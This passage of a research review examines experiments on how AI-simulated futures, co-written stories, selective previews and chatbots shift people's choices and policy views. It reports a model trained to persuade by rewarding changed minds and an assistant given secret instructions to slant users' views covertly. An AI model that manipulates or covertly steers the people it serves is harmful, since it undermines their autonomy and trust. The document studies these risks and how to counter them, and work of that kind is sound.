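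Cheng and You's receivers aren't the rational audience that the theory describes, though the two say their results match it. A rational receiver's beliefs must average to its starting belief, so a sender can gain only by exploiting the steps between one answer and the next. If the seven answers stand for evenly spaced levels of belief, the average gain must be less than one point. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit with all three receivers over three rounds, and against Mistral even the untrained 3B model exceeded it with one message. The steps may be uneven, which would allow larger gains, but more likely the receivers were just easy to persuade.

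The experiment also leaves out the part of the theory that matters most for a selector. No sender committed to a test in advance, and the truth of claims about controversial topics isn't known, so no one could check whether a message left out something important. Cheng and You estimated how much information the senders revealed over time by measuring how similar the messages were to one another. This shows whether a sender varies its arguments, but little about what it holds back.

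The results show that a developer can train a model to be more persuasive by rewarding it for changing minds, with no instruction to deceive. Rewarding a preview generator for approval votes would apply the same procedure to displays. The results don't show whether this would work on residents. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, who read 149 of the conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama and judged the changes in Llama's views to be broadly reasonable in direction and size. But nobody measured whether the messages changed the readers' own minds.

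## Experiments in which people met AI-simulated futures

Since 2024, a handful of experiments have shown people AI-simulated futures and recorded what they chose or supported afterwards. Most vary whether people see a simulated future at all, or whether it is presented as a story, a picture or a report. Few vary which futures people see, although that choice gives a selector most of its power.

### Conversations with an older self

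In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) did vary the set of futures for personal decisions. They recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28 and asked each to name an important decision for the coming year that they were unsure about, framed as a choice between two options. About 80% of the decisions concerned education, work or moving. One was whether to go to medical school or trade currencies full-time. Participants said which option they were leaning towards, answered questions about their lives and hopes, and uploaded a photo and a voice recording.

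Software then aged each face by 30 years, animated it and cloned the voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the "memories" of an older self who had taken a particular option, and drew on them to answer the participant's questions aloud. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups:

- 37 people met nobody, thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready (the control group);
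- 38 met an older self who had chosen A;
- 39 met an older self who had chosen B;
- 38 met both of these, one after the other;
- 40 met both and also a third self, who had chosen an option C that the system invented.

For someone torn between medicine and engineering, option C might be to become a professor of bioengineering. The conversations lasted seven to ten minutes in total, and afterwards everyone stated their preference again.

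| Older selves met | Change in preference | Share | Control group | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | switched to A | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) | 0.068 |
| B only | switched to B | 15.4% (6 of 39) | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | switched either way | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 10.8% (4 of 37) | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | chose C | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 2.7% (1 of 37) | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conversations had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for showing only one side are above that threshold, and the evidence for option A is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.068 suggests. A one-tailed Fisher's exact test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, gives 0.17 for 7 of 38 against 3 of 37. The same test reproduces the reported p-values for the groups that met two or three selves,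 while a two-tailed test gives about 0.03 for each. For option B, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report the control group's rate as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. The lower figure, which corresponds to one person, fits their other totals.

The groups were too small to answer this question. A study needs about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 18%.

Comparing each group with people who met nobody also mixes the effect of which futures people saw with the effect of talking to an animated older self for several minutes. Comparing the groups that met different selves isolates the first effect. When only the A self appeared, 7 of 38 people moved to A, and when both selves appeared, 8 of 38 did. For B, the numbers were 6 of 39 when only the B self appeared and 5 of 38 when both did. In this sample, then, showing one future alone moved about as many people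 to it as showing both. Leaving out the other future could still have stopped some people from moving to that one, and a full test would have to count them too.

UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* concludes that a single future self can subtly steer a decision, while several help people weigh trade-offs. That may be true, but the experiment offers stronger evidence that talking to simulated older selves makes people more willing to change their minds.

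The result for option C is more relevant to agenda-setting. Eight people ended up preferring an option that a computer had added to their list. However, according to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers didn't give the control group a specific third option and only asked them whether they would choose a path they hadn't considered. A line of text naming option C might have worked as well as the avatar. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that the new option might tap people's deeper desires or lead them down a bad path, and that companies can already sell inferior products by making them look shiny and new. He would also have liked the control group to talk to a living person.

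We don't know whether any of the changes lasted, because participants stated their preferences minutes after the conversation and nobody followed up with them. Those who switched reported weaker intentions to act on their choice than those who didn't.

The researchers also made every simulated life turn out well, in all the avatar groups. The system aimed for "the best realistic version of each path", because imagining bad futures can cause distress. This is considerate, but it is like showing only the "best" column of the table with the flood, where plan A beats plan B by 10 to 3. A currency trader's best realistic life may look just as good as a doctor's. The two careers probably differ more in how often things go wrong, and the avatars didn't show that difference. The philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot that takes people through how each option might turn out for better or worse,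 in exercises that last hours.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that the technology could be abused, imagining a career-advice service that has deals with certain employers and generates its most vivid future selves for those employers' jobs. Users might not notice the influence because it would come through their own face and voice. The researchers recommend showing several paths by default and telling users when a system shows only one. Users would then know when alternatives were missing, but not that every future they saw had gone well.

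A related experiment varied the number of futures people saw. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues showed 209 people aged 18 to 24 either one or six AI-generated careers, or sent them to a government careers website. Half of the careers in each set of six came from what participants said they wanted, and the system inferred the other half from their answers. People who saw six careers felt more connected to their future selves than the website group did (p = 0.025), but people who saw one didn't differ significantly from the website group. Commitment to a career rose among those who saw one and fell among those who saw six, though neither change was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, whoever selects the futures could encourage people to commit by showing one, or to keep looking by showing many. The experiment can't establish this, partly because the single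 future also came with a more developed story.

### Stories that people write with an AI

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran two much larger experiments on public policy. Participants fill in a form about their daily life and then write a story in which some event happens to them. Four AI agents help, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. The Initializer writes how the event begins for this particular person, and the participant sees this opening at the top of the screen.
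2. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect the person.
3. The Storyteller joins the opening and the effects into a plot.
4. The Autocompleter reads the person's profile, the plot and the story so far, and suggests a few words whenever the writer pauses.

Writers press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. They accepted about one in six.

In the science funding experiment, a third of the 1,007 participants spent six minutes writing about a health problem for which the earliest specialist appointment was 14 months away. The scheduler in the story blames the wait on the loss of a training grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In the satellite security experiment, a third of the 894 participants wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites that disables navigation, card payments and phones for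 days.

Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert-written text on the same issue, either a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy or a scenario from a NATO workshop about a satellite attack. The other used the same software to write an unrelated story in which they met a celebrity or in which sounds turned into colours. Comparison with the first group shows whether co-writing does more than reading, and comparison with the second shows how much of the effect comes from writing with an AI on any subject.

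The researchers measured participants' attitudes to the policy and their closeness to the issue, meaning how relevant it felt to their own lives. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing different scales.

| Issue | Compared with | Closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | expert text | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
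| Satellite security | expert text | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | unrelated story | 0.90 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.67 is large for seven minutes of writing. If attitudes follow a bell curve, it would place the average participant above about three quarters of the comparison group. On one question, participants rated from 0 to 100 how high a priority satellite security grants should be. The average was 74 after the satellite story and 62 after the unrelated one.

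Both stories made their issues feel equally close, but only the satellite story changed attitudes much. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. In the two years before September 2026, about 30 times as many American national news stories mentioned science funding as mentioned satellite security. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in the control groups' attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellites. When participants commented on the task, they were also about twice as likely to mention an existing view on science funding as one on satellites.

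In the science experiment, the story's effect differed with how much people said they knew about science funding. Among those who said they knew little, the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert text, and by 0.21 compared with the unrelated story. Among the rest, the effect was practically zero.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Even participants who knew more about satellite security shifted their views by about half a standard deviation, more than those who knew least about science funding. The experiments also asked different questions. The satellite experiment asked seven, about the importance of satellite security, spending on it and opposing cuts. The science experiment asked only two, and one was how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade. Someone could read a story about a 14-month wait, want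 the grant back, and still give the same answer to that question. The researchers found little evidence for other explanations, such as the updated software, but they didn't vary how settled people's views were, so familiarity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

If it's right, whoever selects the futures has the most power over issues that people haven't thought about. Many previews of consequences will cover such issues, because people have less need to simulate consequences they already know.

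Feeling in charge of the story did not appear to make participants harder to influence. They rated whether they or the writing assistant had controlled it, and the ratings had almost no relation to their policy attitudes (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Neither the amount of AI text they accepted nor their opinion of AI was related to those attitudes either. These are correlations among people who all wrote the story, so they don't show what would happen if a designer gave users more control. Participants could control the sentences, but the researchers had already chosen the attack, its cause and its ending. They instructed the agents to continue the disruption, with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". One participant in the science experiment complained that the suggestions stuck to the original problem when the participant wanted to find a way to solve it.

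Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that their system could make real or invented risks feel personal to a chosen audience. They expect it to be less dangerous than AI content that people only read, because users write for themselves and can reject suggestions. They told participants the general scenario beforehand, but note that someone else could skip this step and would control both the scenario and how hard the agents steer. Their results suggest that writing for oneself is a weak safeguard, because co-writing changed attitudes more than reading did, and people who felt in control held much the same views as people who didn't.

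Both stories showed harm that more public money might have prevented, but not what else that money would buy. In one of the science questions, participants said what share of federal spending should go to the NIH. The average answer was 19% after the story about the missed appointment and 17% in each control group, although the real share is below 1%. People who give such answers probably aren't thinking about pensions, schools or defence. A second story, about a clinic that closes to pay for the research grant, would remind them that the money has other uses. The researchers list tests of positive futures as future work, but a positive story about science funding would still leave out those other uses.

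### Attractive futures, and good and bad ones together

An earlier experiment showed people only an attractive future. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (2024), Dubey, Hardy and colleagues used AI to redraw American streets without cars. Across two studies with 3,129 participants, the images significantly increased support for a transport bill. MIT Sloan describes the bill as a hypothetical $500 billion investment in public transport and walkability that would halve a city's dependence on cars. Support rose most among Republicans, whose average, according to MIT Sloan, was 3.5 with no images, 3.7 with cartoon-like images and 4.8 with the AI images.

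Participants knew what the bill would cost, but a picture of a pleasant street can't show a longer journey to work or a shop that has lost its customers. Together with the satellite experiment, this result suggests that a selector can raise support for spending either with an attractive picture of what the money buys or with a frightening story about going without it. We can't tell which works better, because the two experiments differ in almost everything else.

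In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of 2050 from a climate simulator. Each parent saw both a good future with strong climate policies and a bad one with limited action. One group read a factual report. The others read AI-written letters in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, whose name, age and home town they had supplied.

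The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. On a seven-point scale, support changed by −0.01 with the stranger's letters and −0.05 with the child's. The margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points. Parents who read letters thought the good future less likely than those who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's.

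Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that showing contrasting futures in one message may make the good one harder to believe, and that designers should test stories with a single outcome. Such tests would be worth doing, but the contrast alone can't explain their result, since the report described both futures too. Something about the letters must have mattered, perhaps the level of detail. Some of the satellite writers also found their story too dramatic to believe.

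The experiment also shows how easily a balanced preview can become one-sided. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, 32% didn't read both futures. The researchers had decided in advance to leave these parents out of the main analysis. That is reasonable for testing the letters, but it leaves the effect on readers who stop early unknown. It also makes the comparison between the report and the letters less reliable. The final groups contained 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of letters, so more parents probably dropped out while reading letters, and those who finished may have been unusually patient or concerned. On a real city's website, whoever sets the order would choose which future is seen by residents who close the page after reading only one.

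### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different sets of futures from one simulator on one policy issue. The older-selves experiment varied the options, but its futures were personal and always happy. The experiments on science, satellites and streets each showed one kind of future. The climate letters varied the format, as did *Beyond the Townhall*, the experiment with the redesigned street in Lausanne. *We Saw the Future and We Felt Something*, a conference abstract, comes closer by describing a comparison of visual framings of AI-generated climate images, but a selector chooses more than the framing.

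The housing vote would make a good test. Researchers would run one simulator many times for both plans, store the results and change nothing afterwards. They would then randomly assign participants to one of five displays:

- futures in which the compact plan does well compared with the edge plan;
- futures in which it does badly;
- an equal number of each;
- a random sample of all the runs;
- no futures, only a written description of the two plans.

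Each display with futures would contain the same number of them, in the same format and at the same length. Every statement would match the simulator's output, and everyone would then vote on the same ballot. The difference in votes between people who saw only favourable futures and people who saw only unfavourable ones would measure how far this selector can shift votes on this decision. Comparing both groups with people who saw a random sample would show which display had pulled people further from what the simulator predicts. The balanced display needs its own group because showing equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable futures can also mislead people, for example if the plan does well in nine runs out of ten.

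Such an experiment would need more people than most of those described above. It would need almost 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points around an even split. For a gap of five points, which is still larger than the margin in close referendums, it would need about 1,600 per group.

Vividness is harder to control for, because a flood makes a better story than slightly lower rent, and an unfavourable display might sway people more simply because its futures are more exciting. Researchers could ask other people beforehand to rate how vivid and believable each future is, then match the displays on those ratings. This would isolate the effect of selection but understate a real selector's power, since a real selector could pick the most exciting futures. A larger experiment could include both matched and unmatched displays.

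Participants should also estimate how often the compact plan does well across all runs. If people who saw only good futures give a high estimate, they are treating the display as a fair sample, which is selection neglect. If their estimates are accurate but their votes still shift, the display has probably worked through salience instead. Telling a random half of participants how the researchers chose the futures would test whether disclosure helps.

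After the vote, the researchers could show everyone the futures they hadn't seen and let them vote again, then have them vote a third time a month later. If the votes converge and stay that way, a selector's influence is easy to undo. If they don't, correcting a slanted preview after people have seen it will not be enough.

The open-source As-If Machine could be used to run a version of this comparison. Its scenarios sit in a plain text file that a researcher can edit, so the same four agents could help one group write about a satellite attack and another about the services their town gave up to pay for satellite security. Repeating the comparison for science funding would test whether the choice of futures matters less when people already have settled views.

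## Experiments on emphasis, framing and covert slant

Psychologists and political scientists tested the effects of emphasis long before AI could simulate a future. They edited news programmes, asked people to imagine events, gave forecasters best-case and worst-case scenarios, and described the same numbers in different words. Together with recent work on chatbots, these experiments are the best available guide to the result of the missing experiment.

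### Edited news

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to come to Yale University on consecutive days and watch the previous evening's news. The participants thought they were helping to evaluate news programmes, but the researchers had edited the middle of the broadcasts with real stories from an archive. Over four days, one group saw 17 minutes about weaknesses in American defence, another saw 15 minutes about pollution, and a third saw 21 minutes about inflation. Each group saw nothing about the other two problems, so the experiment combined emphasis with selective disclosure.

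A day after the last broadcast, the participants rated the importance of several national problems on a scale from 4 to 20. Those who had watched the pollution stories rated pollution about two points higher than the others did, after adjusting for their earlier answers, and moved it from fifth to second in their ranking. The defence stories raised the rating for defence by about one point. In a smaller experiment a few months earlier, defence had risen from sixth place to second. The inflation stories had no effect, probably because participants already rated inflation 18.5 out of 20 on average.

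The groups had only 13 to 15 members each, which makes the evidence for priming weak. Among viewers of the defence stories, opinions of President Carter's record on defence correlated at 0.88 with opinions of his overall performance, compared with 0.53 among the other viewers. The gaps for pollution (0.63 against 0.42) and inflation (0.63 against 0.39) are in the same direction, but chance could easily produce them in groups this small. Gabriel Lenz questioned the survey evidence for priming in 2009, when he showed that people who seem to give an issue more weight have often just learned where their preferred politician stands and adopted that position.

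Agenda-setting has held up better. In 2007, Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.53 between news coverage and public concern. As with the Chapel Hill study, the correlation can't show whether coverage causes concern or concern causes coverage. In *Messages received*, the political scientist Larry Bartels called laboratory experiments the most convincing demonstrations of media effects so far, but warned that their results might not carry over to ordinary life. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White answered part of that objection in 2017 by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the stories increased national Twitter discussion of their subject by about 63% of a normal day's volume.

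The more counterarguments the New Haven viewers listed against the edited news, the less their sense of the problem's importance rose (a correlation of −0.40). Political knowledge was the best predictor of who argued. Residents would probably be less able to resist a slanted preview, because few know enough about sewers to dispute a repair bill in the 2060s, while plenty could dispute a story about defence spending.

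### Imagined events

Imagining an event also tends to make people think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference. Carroll attributed the effect to people judging how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

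The effect can also influence behaviour. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that 47% of homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. Repetition may strengthen the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 people rated future events they had imagined many times as more plausible than those they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60).

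But imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who imagined symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Something similar may explain why the letters from 2050 made the good climate future seem less likely to parents. A selector who wanted people to dismiss a future could therefore include it in the preview but describe it abstractly.

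### One scenario, or both extremes

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) came closest to running the missing experiment, in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They held workshops at American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, logistics executives and government planners, and they knew the agency would use their advice. The project had already prepared four scenarios of the future. The researchers sorted the experts by type of organisation, then randomly assigned each one to a single scenario. The experts read a brochure about their scenario, watched a video and discussed it in a group for part of the morning.

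Afterwards, the experts became more favourable to investments that did well in their own scenario and less favourable to those that did badly. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no comparison group without a scenario. The experts had also just voted with poker chips, in front of their group, on how useful each investment would be in that scenario, and some may have repeated that answer when asked for their overall view. Still, they were specialists judging projects in their own field, and they had good reason to remember that their scenario was only one of several.

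In the afternoon, all the experts saw every scenario. By then, 70% of the individual judgements at one workshop had changed in some way since the start, but average confidence was almost the same (0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is certainty). Checking only for changes in confidence would therefore have missed the scenarios' effect. At another workshop, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%.

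Showing people both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, to avoid a one-sided preview, can make their forecasts less accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. The researchers had generated the charts by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the charts missed it by an average of 16.9 units. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed it by 24.3 units if the scenarios were mild and 23.4 if they were extreme. Forecasting software missed it by 10.7 units.

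The students apparently relied on whichever scenario matched the most recent sales figure and discounted the other. Seeing two extremes didn't make them more aware of uncertainty either, since nearly every student in all three groups was overconfident, by about the same amount. If residents behave this way, a display with one flooded future and one dry one could lead them to expect floods after a wet winter and forget about them after a dry summer.

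Seeing a second scenario can change how people read the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), people forecast product demand and a stock index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Seeing a second, opposite scenario should not have affected these forecasts, but it made them more extreme, and people were also more confident in them. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) compared giving people a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. According to Goodwin and colleagues, scenarios raised confidence there too.

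*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) found that extreme futures did change decisions. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did reasonably well across all the futures, largely because they paid more attention to the worst ones. In the flood example, this would favour plan B. That might be a wise choice, but the person who picked the format would have influenced it.

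### The same numbers in different words

In the best-known framing experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, students chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first.

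A 2014 replication with 36 samples of participants found an effect about half as large. Researchers also dispute what the effect means. The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. Anton Kühberger reported in 1995 that the effect mostly disappears when the description says what happens to everybody, and David Mandel showed in 2014 that many people take "200" to mean "at least 200". If they are right, much of this framing effect comes from the omission, and a preview could prevent it by giving both numbers.

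That would not help with frames that stress different considerations. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested such frames on a proposal to limit urban growth. One strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and a strong argument against it was that it would make housing more expensive. People who read only one of these arguments moved towards the side it supported. People who read both ended up close to those who had read neither. A weak argument did little against a strong one and sometimes pushed people the other way.

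This is good evidence that competition limits framing, but people have to hear both sides, and both sides need a strong case. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2010, people who met the two sides weeks apart usually gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. However, people who evaluated each argument as they read it tended to keep the opinion they formed first. A council that releases its preview just before the vote would benefit from the usual tendency to favor the later side.

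### Open persuasion by chatbots

Conversation is the most effective form of AI persuasion that researchers have measured. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points further. Fifty-six debaters, all at least semifinalists in major international competitions, moved them 8.3 points further, though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters who returned after two days of practice against the AI that had beaten them reached 9.7. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen,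 Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. The slower AI also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect.

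Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The researchers worry about persuaders who make things up, but the finding also implies that a selector loses little persuasive power by being truthful. For example, a housing preview can contain 37 correct figures that all favour the compact plan.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline is less reassuring for a city that will vote soon.

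### Covert slant in everyday use

In these experiments, people were paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that slipped its arguments into ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search and the other usual features, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Two other groups used an unmodified assistant throughout, and one of these then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

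The researchers also ran a side experiment during the first four weeks, paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant gave half of them a favourable picture and the other half a balanced one. The table shows how far each treatment moved opinion in the intended direction, in standard deviations.

| What participants received | Compared with | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
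| Eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income | unmodified assistant | 0.034 |
| Slanted discussion of social media | balanced discussion | 0.168 |
| One open argument about basic income | unrelated conversation | 0.36 |

On a hypothetical ballot, the covert remarks would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open argument would have changed it by 21. One reason for the gap is that people seldom discuss anything related to basic income. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received one by only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose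 habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably also a weak argument, since the covert group read a median of 54 words naming basic income in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

A slanted preview has neither of these weaknesses, because anyone who opens it is already looking at the subject and it covers nothing else. The closest comparison is therefore the discussion of social media, in which everyone had the same subject and only the balance of the answers differed. That discussion shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, which would change about 7 votes in 100 if opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split. Three weeks later the effect had shrunk to 0.101, or about 4 votes in 100. These conversions are rough, since the same method gives 14 points for the open argument and the researchers estimated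 21.

Looking neutral may matter less than expected. Participants were far more likely to think that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. Even the covert version aroused some suspicion, and its users were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. For a preview, the main benefit of looking neutral may be access to official channels. A city would be unlikely to put a campaigner's chatbot on its official referendum page, but it would publish its own preview there.

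In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but the AI did not detectably increase their confidence when it tried to. A slanted preview of a plan might therefore do more to make opponents doubt their view than to make supporters surer of theirs.

### Warning people in advance

A selector or a regulator could tell people that a preview may be slanted. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans, who then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. The warning explained that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may present information selectively and emphasise one side. The conversations were about denser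 housing and zoning reform in the first of two experiments, and about one of 15 questions from a long-running election survey in the second.

Overall, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some participants got a more specific warning, in which they were also told which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the specific one by 3.5. That difference is far from statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out the specific warning being about three points better or worse. Neither warning covered what the chatbot had left out.

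A general warning is easy to put on every preview without first checking which ones are slanted. But every participant in these experiments talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so we don't know how the warning affects people's response to an honest preview. Warned residents might also discount a sound flood forecast by half. The warning didn't significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI, but people could keep that trust and still doubt a particular forecast.

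### Are fears of steering exaggerated?

Sceptics have a strong case that laboratory studies overstate a selector's power because they remove what normally protects people. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Velez and colleagues moved the vote by only about a point with covert persuasion, even though they chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be soft and used models that were highly persuasive in open argument. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, which can cancel a frame's effect completely. Any effect that remains tends to fade within months, a short warning removes about half of the immediate effect, and users notice and dislike even a restrained slant.

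This is probably right for a preview of a heated national question. But a local vote on housing, or a decision about values that few people have considered, lacks several of those protections. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give little guidance. An official preview may reach nearly every voter and have no competing preview. In most of the chatbot experiments, people also began with an opinion the AI could argue against, so the results show how far existing views move.

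Researchers know much less about how people form a first opinion. Co-writing a story about satellite security had a large effect on attitudes, which suggests that emphasis can matter a great deal when people are forming an opinion, but that experiment measured attitudes straight after the story. If Chong and Druckman's 2010 result applies, people who judge an unfamiliar issue as they watch a preview may keep that judgement after hearing the other side. Nobody seems to have tested this with simulated futures.

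## Re-running a tool with different choices to see what changes

Experiments with people are expensive, and each one can compare only a few displays. Re-running a tool is cheaper. A researcher keeps the users and the data fixed, changes something the designer chose, and counts how often the answer changes. In the flood example, a different headline figure alone changed which plan came out ahead.

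Voting advice applications are the best-measured case because users' answers are easy to store and the output is a simple ranking of parties. A typical application asks for opinions on about 30 policy statements.

Comparing the published results of such applications doesn't isolate the designer's influence. According to figures in Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, the Dutch application Stemwijzer gave the Christian Democrats 11% of its recommendations in 2002, 3% in 2003 and 15% in 2006. The statements changed between those elections, but so did the users and the parties' programmes. In 2006, only 43% of the people who used both Stemwijzer and its rival Kieskompas got the same advice from both. The users were the same in that comparison, but the applications could have differed in how they calculated a match as well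 as in their statements.

### Choosing 36 statements out of 50

Walgrave and colleagues changed only the statements in Doe De Stemtest, an application that the Flemish public broadcaster ran before the 2007 Belgian election. Political scientists from four universities had written a shortlist of 50 statements, such as "High pensions should be taxed more", and balanced it by topic and political direction. The parties and a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians had given their positions on all 50, but the final application had room for 36.

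The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 of the about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50. For each resulting questionnaire, they calculated how closely every respondent agreed with every party and treated the closest party as that respondent's advice.

The advice one person gets can depend on very few statements. Suppose a voter agrees with the socialists on 24 of the 36 statements and with the liberals on 22. If the designer swaps two statements on which the voter agrees only with the socialists for two on which the voter agrees only with the liberals, the liberals win 24 to 22.

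The table shows each party's share of the advice across the 500,000 questionnaires. Each of the first three rows is an alliance of a large party with a small one.

| Party | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Share of the vote in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 39.2% | 7.2 points | 16.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 29.6% |
| Liberals | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 18.8% |
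| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 19.0% |
| Greens | 3.8% | 2.5 points | 6.3% |

The Christian Democrats' share ranged from 5% to 32%, Vlaams Belang's from 4% to 26%, and the liberals' from 0.3% to 23%. Yet any two of these questionnaires have at least 22 of their 36 statements in common, and on average they differ by only about ten.

Extreme results are rare. About 95% of the questionnaires gave the Christian Democrats between 8% and 24%, and the selection the broadcaster used was close to the average for every party. Designers who choose statements without looking at the results will probably be near the average too. But a designer who wants a particular result can search for it. The researchers tried only about one in two million of the possible selections, so a search could probably find more extreme results than theirs.

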